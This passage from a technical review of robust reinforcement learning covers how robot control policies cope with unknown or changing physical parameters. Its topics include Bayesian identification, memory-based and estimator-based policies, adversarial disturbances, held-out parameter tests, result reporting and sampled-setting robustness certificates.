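The paper's method achieved over 50% more coverage of challenging settings than the best existing method. Coverage is the share of challenging settings that a method handles safely. A setting counts as challenging if random sampling never produced a policy that stayed safe in it, but at least one other method did. The comparison included FARR, PAIRED and the p(1 − p) score, on tasks such as driving between other cars and keeping an aircraft in formation. Coverage leaves out feasible settings that every method failed to solve, so it doesn't measure how much of the feasible region remains uncovered. The results come from only three training runs per method.

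Further tests suggest why the method worked. In a task where a hopper could start above a gap between two platforms, the method had directed about a third of its samples to the gap by the middle of training, and the agent eventually learned to recover from there. On the driving task, coverage dropped sharply without the exploratory draws. Without the store of old settings, the agent failed on more of the settings that an agent trained with random sampling could handle.

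### When the agent cannot see the setting

These results apply less directly to hidden friction or mass. In several tasks, including the hopper, the parameter is only a starting position. More importantly, the policy receives θ as an input, so it can behave differently in each setting. If every setting is feasible on its own, a policy that sees θ can in principle handle them all. This isn't true of an agent that has to act before it knows θ, as the T-mazes show.

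The method also assumes deterministic dynamics. If random gusts made even the best policy fail 95% of the time in some setting, the agent would still have a 99.4% chance of staying safe at least once in 100 episodes, and the method would record the setting as feasible. Designers could require a minimum success rate instead, but judging each setting would then take many episodes, and a low rate could again result from a poor policy. The paper leaves random dynamics to future work and notes that plain random sampling handles them more easily.

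## Can the agent identify the parameter values after deployment?

The agent can often identify parameter values after deployment, at least for parameters that quickly affect the results of its actions. A robot that slips at every other step has evidence that the floor is icy, and it loses return if it ignores that evidence when choosing how to walk.

Suppose the warehouse robot could recognise the floor immediately and then use the best of its four policies, which is Fast on dry floors, Moderate on wet ones and Cautious on ice. Its mean return would be 95.4, compared with 91.6 for Fast alone. Its average return over the worst 10% of cases would be 54, compared with 50 for Moderate alone. Its worst-case return would be 30, the same as Cautious, and its largest regret would be 0. None of the four policies alone does better on any of these objectives. In practice, the robot needs time to recognise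 the floor and may fall before it does.

### A hidden part of the state

One way to describe the problem is to add θ to the state. The full state is then (s, θ), of which the agent observes only s. Two robots with identical joint angles may need different actions if one has been slipping and the other has not, so the best policy depends on the history as well as on s. The agent can summarise the history as a belief over settings, using Bayes' rule:

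P(θ | history) ∝ P(θ) · ∏ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, θ).

Every observed transition raises the probability of the settings that predicted it well and lowers the probability of the others.

Suppose a floor has a 98% chance of being dry and a 2% chance of being icy. When the robot walks fast, it slips on 10% of its steps on a dry floor and 60% on ice. A slip is six times as likely on ice, so each slip multiplies the odds of ice by 6. A step without a slip multiplies them by 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. If the robot slips on its first three steps, the probability of ice rises from 2% to 11%, then 42%, then 82%. Given the warehouse returns, Cautious is the better choice once the probability of ice exceeds two thirds, so the robot should slow down after the third slip. If it doesn't slip on its fourth step, the probability falls to 66%, just below the threshold, and Fast is the better choice again.

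A policy can also benefit from memory without identifying θ. For example, in the pair of systems from Fujinami and colleagues, a is either 1.1 or −1.1. No fixed k stabilises both systems, but the rule uₜ = −0.5·xₜ₋₁ does. Two uncontrolled steps multiply the position by a², which is 1.21 in either case, so the policy can tell from the previous position which way to push without knowing the sign of a. Without noise, a deviation of 1 shrinks to about 0.1 in four steps.

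### Policies with memory

The simplest design is to train a policy with memory on many settings of θ. The policy is usually a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. It does not receive θ as an input and is not trained to output an estimate of it. Through training, it learns to use the history in ways that raise the return. After deployment, the network's weights stay fixed while its internal state changes.

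*Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) compares this design with memoryless policies and reports that the policies with memory coped with more variation during training and generalised better to the real dynamics. Earlier researchers had varied friction and latency while training a memoryless policy to pivot an object in a gripper, and that policy worked on a physical robot without further training. *VIRAL* (2025), a project that trains humanoid robots in simulation to walk and handle objects by sight, found that policies with a history consistently outperformed one that saw only the current step, and that longer histories helped further. Some of this benefit may come from remembering things that have left the camera's view, rather than from inferring hidden physics.

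Mueller and colleagues trained a recurrent policy to hedge a financial contract when the volatility of the share price was hidden, then trained a second network to predict the volatility from the policy's internal state. The predictions became more accurate as the policy trained, although its training objective did not include estimating volatility. This shows that the internal state contained information about the volatility, but not that the policy used all of it.

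### An explicit estimator

The second design uses two networks. In *Preparing for the Unknown* (2017), a "universal policy" takes the state and the parameter values as inputs, and a separate network estimates those values from the last few states and actions. Designers train the universal policy by reinforcement learning across the parameter space and the estimator by supervised learning, since the simulator provides the true values for as many labelled examples as they want. They can also inspect the estimator's output much more easily than a recurrent policy's internal state.

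The agent's performance can depend heavily on the quality of the estimator. In *Concurrent Policy Blending and System Identification for Generalized Assistive Control*, Bhan, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2022) simulated a robot arm that scratches an itch for a person with weak joints, a limited range of motion and involuntary movements. They trained one policy for each impairment and another network to combine the three policies' actions based on 12 estimated parameters. Over 100 test episodes with all three impairments, the average score was 9.0 with the true parameter values, 8.7 with a Kalman filter (a standard method for estimating hidden quantities from noisy measurements) and 5.3 with a learned estimator. A single policy trained with domain randomisation scored 1.3.

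Estimation was easy for the Kalman filter because Bhan and colleagues assumed that the robot could measure the parameters directly, with some noise. The low score for domain randomisation is hard to interpret because that policy trained on different ranges and did not combine specialists. The clearest comparison is among the three versions that combined specialists, where using the less accurate estimator lost about 40% of the score.

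A single estimate also doesn't show how uncertain it is. Suppose friction is 0.8 on dry floors and 0.2 on ice, and the robot's observations make the two equally likely. An estimator that minimises squared error will output 0.5, and the universal policy will then walk as if friction were 0.5, which is wrong for both floors.

### Updating the simulator between trials

In the third design, the designers use data from the real system to correct the distribution of simulated settings, then train again. Rajeswaran and colleagues combined this with EPOpt, their method of training on the worst episodes. Each round has four steps:

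1. Train a robust policy on the current distribution of settings.
2. Run it for one episode in the target environment.
3. Draw many settings and weight each one by its prior probability and by how well it predicts the recorded transitions, correcting for how often the sampling method draws it.
4. Fit a new distribution to the weighted settings.

The third step needs a simulator with some randomness, because in a deterministic one, even the smallest unexplained deviation would give every setting a probability of zero.

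In a test of the method, a hopper's torso mass and ground friction were far from the values that the initial distribution favoured. After 5 episodes in the target environment, the return exceeded 2,500, roughly the level at which the hopper stays upright for a whole episode. The distribution closely matched the true setting after 10 episodes, and the policy was good after 11. Training from scratch in the target environment with trust region policy optimisation would have taken more than 20,000 episodes to reach the same level.

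This is a large reduction, but the target was another simulated hopper, so some setting in the family matched it exactly. The count of 11 also excludes the simulated episodes used for retraining in every round. Only two parameters were unknown, and Rajeswaran and colleagues acknowledge that their sampling becomes computationally demanding as parameters are added.

The other two designs can adapt within an episode, but in the third, the designers retrain the agent between episodes. This suits slow changes such as wear, but it is too slow for sudden ones, such as a robot stepping onto ice.

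### What experience cannot reveal

Some parameters stay uncertain until it is too late to use them. *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets* describes a robot arm that must insert a peg into one of two boxes. The nearer box accepts only small pegs, and the farther one accepts any size. The robot can learn how far its arm travels per command from a few movements, but it can't learn the peg's size until it tries to insert the peg.

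The paper calls a setting non-identifiable if another setting would give every history the same probability under the same policy. Whether a parameter is identifiable therefore depends on what the agent does and how long it has. Confusing two settings may be harmless, so the paper measures the most the agent could lose by following the best policy for a setting that looks the same instead of the best policy for the true setting. This loss is high for a large peg, because a policy suited to small pegs would choose the wrong box.

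The paper's method, SIRSA, reduces the agent's uncertainty about the parameters where it can and trains the agent to act cautiously about the rest. Each episode starts with an uncertainty set that has a centre and a width. At every step, several networks estimate the parameters from recent transitions, and the set is updated to have the average estimate as its centre and the disagreement between estimates as its width. The policy receives the set as an input, and training maximises its CVaR over settings drawn from that set. Once the arm has moved a few times, the set should be narrow for the step size and wide for the peg, so the policy can aim accurately for the farther box.

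Two versions of a navigation task show why it makes sense to combine identification with robustness. When only the agent's speed was unknown, a policy that identified the speed and maximised the average return did better in the worst case than a robust policy that identified nothing. The robust policy did better when only the size of an obstacle was unknown, because the agent could measure the obstacle only by hitting it.

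The next table covers four tasks with several unknown parameters. Each number is the lowest return over 50 settings drawn from an uncertainty set, averaged over 20 sets and ten trained policies.

| Policy | Navigation | Four-legged robot | Half-cheetah | Peg insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPOpt | 36.3 | 172 | 2,272 | 43.2 |
| EPOpt, given the initial set | 37.1 | 183 | 3,806 | 70.6 |
| Identification, average return | 37.6 | 174 | 3,774 | 73.7 |
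| SIRSA | 37.9 | 188 | 4,146 | 83.4 |
| Given the true parameters | 38.6 | 172 | 4,246 | 78.2 |

SIRSA clearly outperforms the other methods on peg insertion and fairly clearly on the half-cheetah, but the differences for the four-legged robot are within the noise. Much of the improvement over plain EPOpt comes from giving the policy information about which settings are plausible at the start. In peg insertion, giving the policy the true parameters did not significantly change the worst case, but it raised the average return from 109.5 to 122.0, which suggests how much uncertainty about the peg still lowered the average.

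Each of SIRSA's networks learns by minimising its squared error, so given enough data they should all guess the same average size for a peg they cannot measure. Their agreement would then look like certainty. Judging by the returns, this did little harm in these tasks. SIRSA also needs the true parameters during training, which usually only a simulator can provide.

### When the parameters change

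An agent that has learned its setting well can be slow to notice when it changes. Suppose the robot that started with a 2% probability of ice assumes that the floor never changes. After 100 steps on a dry floor, with slips at the usual rate, it puts the odds of ice at about 1 in 10²⁵. If it then walks onto ice, it takes about 80 more steps before its probability of ice passes two thirds and it slows down.

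Training with a constant θ encourages this, as in Mueller and colleagues' example of the investment policy. By Doob's theorem, the belief then concentrates on the true value if different values produce different observations. More generally, the expected variance of the belief never increases over time. The policy therefore rarely faces uncertainty about θ late in a training episode.

They fix this by drawing a new θ from the original distribution with a small probability α at each step. With α = 0.01, the walking robot would assign ice a probability of at least 0.02% at the start of each step, and it would recognise the change in about a dozen steps instead of 80. With a much larger α, θ would change at nearly every step, so memory would no longer help.

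In the hedging task with hidden volatility, training in the constant simulator and training in the changing one gave almost the same results when agents were tested in either simulator. The results differed when Mueller and colleagues changed the volatility just before trading began. Compared with training in the constant simulator, training in the changing one reduced the risk measure from 16.4 to 14.9 in its most favourable case and raised it from 5.4 to 5.9 in its least favourable. Average performance in the training simulators had hidden both effects because large changes in volatility were rare there.

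They then tested policies for ten types of contract on the prices of large American companies from 2016 to 2025. Training with changing volatility gave the lowest risk on six of them. On the other four, which included ordinary call and put options, all methods did about equally well, though training with constant volatility did slightly better. During the periods when volatility changed most, the policy trained on constant volatility did worse on five of the ten contracts than a simple formula that gives recent prices more weight.

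Their results come from problems in which the agent's trades do not affect prices, so they apply only partly to robots. Some related evidence comes from the half-cheetah, where SIRSA's average return was 4,913 when the parameters changed every 50 steps, compared with 4,277 for identification without the cautious objective.

### Surviving long enough to learn

An agent that identifies the parameter values after deployment is unprotected until it has gathered enough evidence. Suppose that each slip on ice has a 20% chance of making a robot fall, and that the robot needs three slips to learn that it should slow down. It then has a 49% chance of falling during those slips. The agent therefore still needs a robust policy at the start if some parameter values can cause damage quickly. Rajeswaran and colleagues use a robust policy to collect data for this reason, and SIRSA begins with its widest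 uncertainty set. Chen and colleagues showed that a policy with memory can have low regret, but they assumed that the agent can recover from any mistake.

The agent could learn faster by experimenting. Suppose that stamping a foot reveals whether the floor is icy or dry but lowers the return by 2 points. At the start, when the probability of ice is 2%, knowing the floor would raise the expected return only from 98 to 98.6, so the test is not worthwhile. After three slips, the probability is 82% and knowing the floor would add about 11 points, so the robot should stamp. Without the test, it might stay too cautious for the rest of the episode. If the cautious gait never slips on either floor, a robot that had slipped by chance on a dry floor would get no more evidence to correct its belief.

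In principle, the best history-dependent policy makes these choices automatically, since it accounts for how each action affects later beliefs. Rajeswaran and colleagues note that computing such a policy is difficult for large continuous control tasks. SIRSA does not experiment deliberately, and its tasks contained only parameters that the agent could identify in one step or not at all. These tasks provide little evidence about intermediate cases, where a robot must carry out a careful sequence of movements to learn about a parameter. When the test is risky, such as pressing harder on an object to find out whether it breaks, misjudging the risk could do more harm than the information is worth.

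### When no setting fits

Bayesian updating can compare only the settings that the designers included. It can still find the true setting if the prior gave it a very low probability, although Rajeswaran and colleagues had to draw settings from a broader distribution to do so. As the true parameters moved outside the initial uncertainty set, SIRSA and the identification policy lost return more slowly than the other learned policies. In these tests, however, the simulator contained every parameter that mattered.

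If the agent's model omits a relevant parameter, more data can make the agent confident in a wrong estimate. A robot with a weak battery may conclude that its torso is heavy, because both make it accelerate less than expected. That estimate might work well for walking on level ground, but it would be wrong for landing after a jump, where a heavy torso increases the impact and a weak battery does not.

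Which wrong setting is best depends on what the agent will do with it. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, argue that designers should not fit a simulator M̂ to make its average prediction error small. They should instead minimise

max over π of |J(π, M) − J(π, M̂)|,

where M is the real environment and J is the expected return. A simulator that meets this goal may predict irrelevant details badly, such as the flicker of a television in the background, as long as it gets every policy's return about right.

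Finding the policy with the largest gap directly is hard, so Dann and colleagues train a second policy that earns reward for reaching places where the simulator's predictions are poor. They collect data there, refit the simulator and repeat. On five simulated tasks, this reduced the prediction error in sensitive regions, such as those involving contact with the ground, by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with ordinary fitting to data that under-represented those regions. For the pendulum, greater accuracy in the sensitive regions came with a rise in the average error over all regions, from 0.055 to 0.076.

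In a further test on four control tasks, policies trained only in the learned simulators came close to the best possible return in the target environment. Training failed on three of the four tasks when the simulators were fitted in the ordinary way to data from a reward-seeking policy. However, the method used a million steps in the target environment, compared with at most 11,000 in the hopper experiment, where only two numbers were unknown. It also sends the agent where its predictions are worst. The target environments here were simulated, but a physical robot would often be most likely to fall in those places.

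## Is the agent robust to parameters that were never varied, and how can that be tested?

An agent often copes with changes in a parameter that stayed fixed in training if they affect the robot's motion in much the same way as something that did vary. For example, training with random friction or well-aimed pushes has prepared simulated robots for masses that were not used in training. Such training gives little protection against a different kind of change, such as a delay. To find out which case applies, designers have to deliberately keep some parameters fixed in training and then vary them in tests.

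### A fixed torso mass

In the most direct test, from 2016, Rajeswaran and colleagues trained a hopper with its torso mass fixed at 6 while varying its friction, damping and joint inertia. The policy, which learned from the worst tenth of its episodes, coped with a broad range of torso masses, though a narrower one than a policy that had also trained with varying mass. Hoppers trained with every parameter fixed were unstable at even slightly different masses.

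This has at least two plausible explanations. Random friction and damping may have stopped the policy from relying on the exact timing of one gait. The varied joint inertia also resembles extra mass, because both make the robot accelerate less for a given torque. The experiment can't separate these explanations, since it held out only one parameter. A parameter less similar to the other three would have been a harder test.

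Engineers usually measure the lengths of a robot's limbs carefully and randomise its masses and friction. *Policy Transfer via Kinematic Domain Randomization and Adaptation* (Exarchos, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) instead randomised the limb lengths of a simulated four-legged robot, then tested it in five simulated environments that covered different kinds of modelling error. Varying the lengths generally worked better than varying the dynamics. Randomising a parameter that designers know well can therefore help more than randomising one they are unsure about.

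### Forces that imitate a parameter

Adversaries that push the robot, described earlier, rest on the idea that a modelling error acts like an extra force. Newton's second law shows when this is true. Suppose the simulator gives a body the mass m, but the real mass is m + Δ. When a force F acts on the real body, its acceleration a satisfies (m + Δ)·a = F, or

m·a = F − Δ·a.

The real body therefore moves exactly as the simulated one would with an extra force of −Δ·a. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* extends this argument to a whole robot. Changing the masses, damping, friction or contact properties in a simulator is equivalent to adding joint torques and body forces that depend on the robot's state.

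To imitate the effect of an unmodelled parameter, the extra force must have the right size and direction at each moment. If a foot is 3 kilograms heavier than its simulated version and accelerates forwards at 10 metres per second squared, the equivalent force is 30 newtons backwards. The force reverses when the foot slows down. Independent random pushes would rarely follow this pattern for a whole stride. A trained adversary could follow it, but only if the designers let it push on the foot with at least 30 newtons.

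The robots that Pinto and colleagues trained against an adversary performed better than ordinarily trained ones when either mass or friction changed, as an earlier section reported. When both changed together, the adversarially trained hopper and half-cheetah still had higher returns for most combinations. The team left out the swimmer because changes in mass and friction hardly affect it, so both kinds of training would have looked robust whether or not they were.

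Han, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *H∞ Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Robust Stability Guarantee*, trained agents to balance a pole on a cart, using only one pole length (0.5) and one cart mass (1). During training, an adversary applied disturbances of up to 5 units, while the agent's own commands could reach 20. They then tested the agents on 171 combinations of pole length (0.2 to 2.0) and cart mass (0.4 to 2.0). In most combinations, the agent trained with their method never dropped the pole. An agent trained with a version of Pinto and colleagues' method dropped it more often, but less often than one trained without an adversary.

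The exception was the corner of the grid with short poles and light carts, where all the learned policies did worse than a classical controller calculated from the nominal model. Elsewhere, that controller's performance fell quickly as the parameters changed. Han and colleagues suggest that the learned policies generalise poorly to a system that reacts more sharply to commands than the one in training.

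The size of the disturbances may also have mattered. If we ignore the pole, a commanded force F accelerates a cart of mass 0.4 as much as 2.5F would accelerate the training cart. To imitate the lighter cart, the adversary would have to add 1.5F, which is 30 units at full command, or six times its limit of 5 units. To imitate the heaviest cart, it would have to push against the command with 0.5F, or 10 units at full command. The adversary's disturbances therefore imitate a heavy cart much better than a light one.

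### Delays and dead motors

Some changes are beyond any adversary with a fixed force limit. Suppose that a position x changes according to

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ + dₜ,

where d is a push of at most size D and the policy uses uₜ = −k·xₜ. For k between 0 and 2, the worst sequence of pushes eventually moves x by up to D/(1 − |1 − k|). This is smallest at k = 1, where the policy cancels the whole deviation at every step. Training against pushes alone would therefore lead to k = 1.

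If the sensor reading arrives one step late, each command depends on the previous position. With k = 1 and no pushes, the position then follows xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − xₜ₋₁. A robot that moves from 0 to 1 goes through 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 and 1 again, and never settles. Small pushes at the right moments would make the swings grow without limit. With a gentler policy of k = 0.5, pushes move the robot twice as far when there is no delay, but with the delay its swings shrink by about 30% per step. In this example, the policy that resists pushes best is a poor choice when there is a delay.

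The delay is equivalent to an extra force of k·(xₜ − xₜ₋₁), which grows with the swings. An adversary limited to D can match this force only while the swings are small. Designers can avoid the problem by randomising the delay itself, which adds one parameter.

A dead motor is another difficult case, equivalent to an extra torque that cancels every command to its joint. If the motor can produce 100 newton-metres and the adversary only 50, the agent never experiences the failure. Raising the limit to 100 would let the adversary disable the joint, but also let it do much worse, such as doubling a command at a bad moment. Switching off a random joint in some training episodes would be simpler. The agent might then learn to limp, which is a different skill from resisting pushes.

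Forces also cannot directly represent a faulty sensor, because they change how the robot moves but do not affect the sensor's accuracy. A miscalibrated camera could report an object 2 centimetres from its true position even if the object moved exactly as the simulator predicted.

### Training without a list of parameters

Even simple random forces have worked well on physical robots. In *Crossing the Gap*, Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020) trained policies in simulation for a robot arm to reach, push and slide objects. They compared randomising all the simulator's parameters, of which there were 31 to 67 depending on the task, with keeping them fixed and adding a random force to each moving part at every step. The random forces left only 7 to 13 ranges to choose, and on the real arm they worked at least as well as varying all the parameters.

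This seems to contradict the argument that random pushes imitate a wrong mass poorly. Valassakis and colleagues suggest that random forces can help without imitating the error, because they drive the simulated robot into a wider variety of states, which may include those the real robot reaches. A policy that has learned to recover from these states doesn't need to have been trained on the error that caused them.

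The comparison also allowed each method at most two rounds of adjustment after testing on the real arm, and it is difficult to set dozens of parameter ranges well in two rounds. With more time, randomising the parameters might have performed best. The random forces also required data from the real arm, because the team set the size of the forces by comparing simulated and real movements. To cover sensor noise and delays, the team had to add another 2 to 7 parameters.

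*Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), a review of the field, describes a team that combined both approaches. Sampling parameters uniformly, applying random forces and restricting what the policy observed could be enough for the policy to work on the real robot.

A method from 2021 reduces the designers' choices to a single number. Stanton, Fakoor and colleagues, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Shifting Dynamics During Deployment*, let an adversary shift the next state that the agent uses in its learning update. The agent looks for the policy π that solves

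max over π of min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of Q(s′ + δ, a′),

where s′ is the next state, δ is the shift, a′ is the action that the policy would take in the shifted state and Q estimates the future return. Nothing in this formula refers to mass, friction or any other physical quantity. The designers only choose ε, the largest shift allowed. In the experiments it was about 0.007, and the states had been rescaled to a common range of variation.

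After training, the team changed the robots' masses and friction, which had stayed fixed until then. The method let the hopper, a two-legged walker and the four-legged ant perform well over a wider range of these values. It did not help the half-cheetah or a simulated humanoid. No single value of ε suited all five robots, and the team suggests using the largest value that doesn't noticeably reduce the return in the normal environment. For the half-cheetah and the humanoid, this would produce much the same policy as ordinary training.

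The kind of adversary mattered as well. Stanton and colleagues tried shifting the state in the direction where Q falls fastest, which is the usual way to attack image classifiers. A simple linear adversary that learned its own shifts gave more consistent improvements and did better than random noise. They suspect that Q is too inaccurate for its slope to be reliable, since following it may lead to states where the estimate is wrong instead of states that would harm the agent.

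### A humanoid on a gym mat

The most demanding physical test comes from *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, which used a humanoid robot 180 centimetres tall and weighing about 100 kilograms. In half of the simulated training environments, a small untrained neural network added up to 50 newton-metres of torque to each joint and up to 80 newtons of force to the robot's body. The simulator drew the network's weights at random at the start of each episode and then kept them fixed. Within an episode, the same state therefore always produced the same disturbance, as it would with a wrong parameter.

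The team compared this method with random parameters and with random forces that did not depend on the state. The table shows the average speed of a simulated robot commanded to walk at 0.8 metres per second, with three trained policies for each method.

| Joints in the test | Random parameters | Random forces | State-dependent torques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Highest damping and friction in the random-parameter range | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
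| Added springs | 0.00 in one run, two collapsed | 0.06 | 0.36 |

The added springs are the joint stiffness described in the first section. They produced 250 newton-metres of torque per radian, so their torque exceeded the 50 newton-metre limit once a joint had turned more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). This may be one reason even the best policies slowed to less than half the commanded speed.

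In another simulated test, the ground was soft and uneven and the robot had different feet. All three random-parameter policies fell within 6 seconds. Two of the three random-force policies fell within a minute, and none of the policies trained with state-dependent torques did.

The random-parameter policies were a weak baseline, however. Even with normal joints, they walked at only about half the commanded speed. In a further test, masses, friction and damping varied over the same ranges as in these policies' training, yet they succeeded in 94.1% of episodes, compared with 99.7% for the policies trained with state-dependent torques. The torque-trained policies did impressively well on parameters that never varied in their training, but better-tuned randomisation might have narrowed the gap.

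On the physical robot, policies from all three methods walked about equally well on the laboratory floor. The team then fitted the robot with feet that were 3 kilograms heavier, added batteries to its body and had it walk on a gym mat 6 centimetres thick. On the mat, every random-parameter policy fell. Some of the random-force policies fell or veered badly off course, but all the policies trained with state-dependent torques stayed upright.

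Crossing the 2-metre mat takes only about 5 seconds at the commanded speed, and the team tested only a few policies per method. The result is still good evidence that suitable disturbances can prepare a real robot for a surface its simulator never represented. It provides no evidence about unvaried delays, because all three methods used random delays of up to 10 milliseconds in training.

### Holding out whole parameters

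Designers often test a policy on parameter values outside its training range, such as a mass of 9 after training on masses from 3 to 8. This shows whether the policy can extrapolate along a parameter it has learned to handle, but it is weak evidence of robustness to a parameter that was never varied. To test that robustness, designers can fix one parameter throughout training, vary the others, and then test the policy over the fixed parameter's whole range. Comparing the result with that of a second policy, trained with every parameter varied, shows how much of the lost return could have been recovered by varying the fixed parameter too.

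With ten parameters, holding out each one in turn takes ten training runs, plus one for comparison. Similar parameters should be held out together, since a policy trained with varying joint inertia may easily handle a new torso mass. One run could hold out all parameters related to mass, another those related to contact, and a third those related to timing. If the policy handles new masses and contacts but fails with delays, designers know to model delays more carefully.

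A held-out parameter must also be excluded from tuning. If designers try several force limits and keep the one that works best when the mass changes, their final test on mass will overestimate robustness, even though the mass never varied during training. Stanton and colleagues compared values of ε under changes in mass and friction, which they also used for their main results, so those results may somewhat overstate how well the chosen ε would work for a third kind of change. A stricter procedure would tune ε on mass and report the results on friction.

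These tests can still hold out only parameters that the simulator contains. If the policy tolerates ten of them, it is more likely to tolerate an effect that the simulator omits, particularly if the ten were very different from one another. But the results can't be used to estimate how likely, because the simulator's parameters are not a random sample of the effects in a real robot.

### Reporting the results

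The average return over the test settings can hide complete failures, while the lowest return may come from a setting that no policy could handle. Stanton and colleagues therefore plot the return against the changed parameter, such as mass, and measure the area under the curve. Extending the test range to masses at which every policy fails reduces every policy's lowest return to the same level but hardly changes the areas.

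Like an average, the area can hide failures. Suppose designers test masses from 0.5 to 2.0 times the normal value. One policy earns 3,000 everywhere, which gives an area of 4,500. Another earns 4,000 at most masses but 0 in a band 0.2 wide, which gives an area of 5,200. The second policy looks more robust, although it fails completely at some ordinary masses. Reporting a low percentile next to the area would reveal the problem. The second policy fails in 13% of the range, so its 10th percentile is 0.

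A percentile is clear only if the report states what was ranked. For the hopper, Rajeswaran and colleagues rank returns over a grid of parameter settings, so their 10th percentile describes unfavourable settings. Pinto and colleagues rank 50 policies that started from different random networks, so their 10th percentile describes an unlucky training run. Designers can discard a policy from an unlucky run and train another, but the agent still has to work in unfavourable settings, such as on an icy floor.

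The lowest return found in testing is also worth reporting, but, as with an adversary's search, it is only an upper limit on the true worst-case return. A report should state how many settings the search covered and how they were chosen, because a minimum over 20 random settings is much weaker evidence of robustness than the same minimum from a search designed to find failures.

### Certificates from sampled settings

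Random test settings can support a formal guarantee. Let G be a level of performance that the designers want to promise. The risk of a policy π is the probability that a new setting θ gives a lower performance:

risk(π, G) = P{ θ : J(π, θ) < G }.

A certificate states that, with confidence 1 − η, this risk is at most ε. If the designers know the policy's exact performance in N new random settings, and G is the lowest of these, then

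ε = 1 − η^(1/N).

This is the earlier calculation about random draws in another form. With 300 settings and 99% confidence (η = 0.01), ε is 1.5%.

In practice, designers must estimate performance in each setting from a limited number of runs. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) extends the certificate to this case. The researchers sample one group of settings for training and another for verification. In each verification setting, they use simulated runs to calculate a lower bound on the policy's performance that holds with at least 99.99% probability. G is then the lowest of these bounds.

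With 300 verification settings, the probability that all the limits are correct could be as low as 0.9999³⁰⁰, or 97%, which is too low for 99% confidence. The method therefore allows for a few wrong limits, which makes ε larger.

One of their examples is a simulated drone that has to reach a target without hitting obstacles, in settings described by 15 parameters. With 99% confidence, the drone's probability of success is at least 0.71 in all but 2.7% of settings. In a check on 1,000 new settings, the policy fell below 0.71 in only 0.3% of them, so the certificate was correct but conservative. The guarantee is also weaker than it may seem, because a drone could crash on 29% of its flights in a setting that meets it.

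Designers can raise G by ignoring the worst few verification settings, but this also raises the risk. Ignoring the worst 5 of the 300 settings raised the limit on the drone's risk to 5.2%, and the observed risk was 2.3%. Ignoring the worst 10 raised the limit to 7.5% and the observed risk to 5.7%.

### The distribution behind the certificate

All these guarantees require deployment settings to come from the same distribution as the verification settings. Suppose designers verify a drone on 300 summer days and then fly it all year. If winter conditions make up 20% of its flying days and the policy always falls below G in them, the total risk could be as high as 0.8 × 2.7% + 20%, or about 22%. The verification settings must also be independent, so 300 flights in a single windy week would not count as 300 settings.

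A small change in the distribution matters less. If no setting becomes more than twice as likely as it was during verification, the risk can at most double, to 5.4%. But there is no such limit for conditions that could not have appeared in the sample.

Whether the certificate covers an unvaried parameter therefore depends on where the verification settings come from. The method can be used without knowing the parameters' values, or even which parameters there are. If every verification setting were a new day outdoors with a real drone, humidity, battery wear and effects nobody had named would vary between settings, and the certificate would cover them. But if the settings come from a simulator that holds battery voltage constant, the certificate covers only drones with that voltage.

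Verification is difficult in real settings. Schnitzer and colleagues used up to a million runs in each verification setting, or up to 300 million in total, which is possible only in simulation. Designers could use fewer runs, but each lower limit would then be looser and G would usually be lower. They would still need hundreds of independent settings to certify a risk of a few per cent.

The rover method from an earlier section, also by Schnitzer and colleagues, certifies a policy only for the environment that produced the data, so designers don't have to assume anything about a distribution of settings. But the guarantee doesn't hold if their formulas leave out a parameter that matters.

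*Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* also describes policies that had a probabilistic guarantee of transfer and worked on the real platform in two experiments. These successes are encouraging but do not confirm the guarantee, because the real platform was not a random draw from the simulator's distribution.
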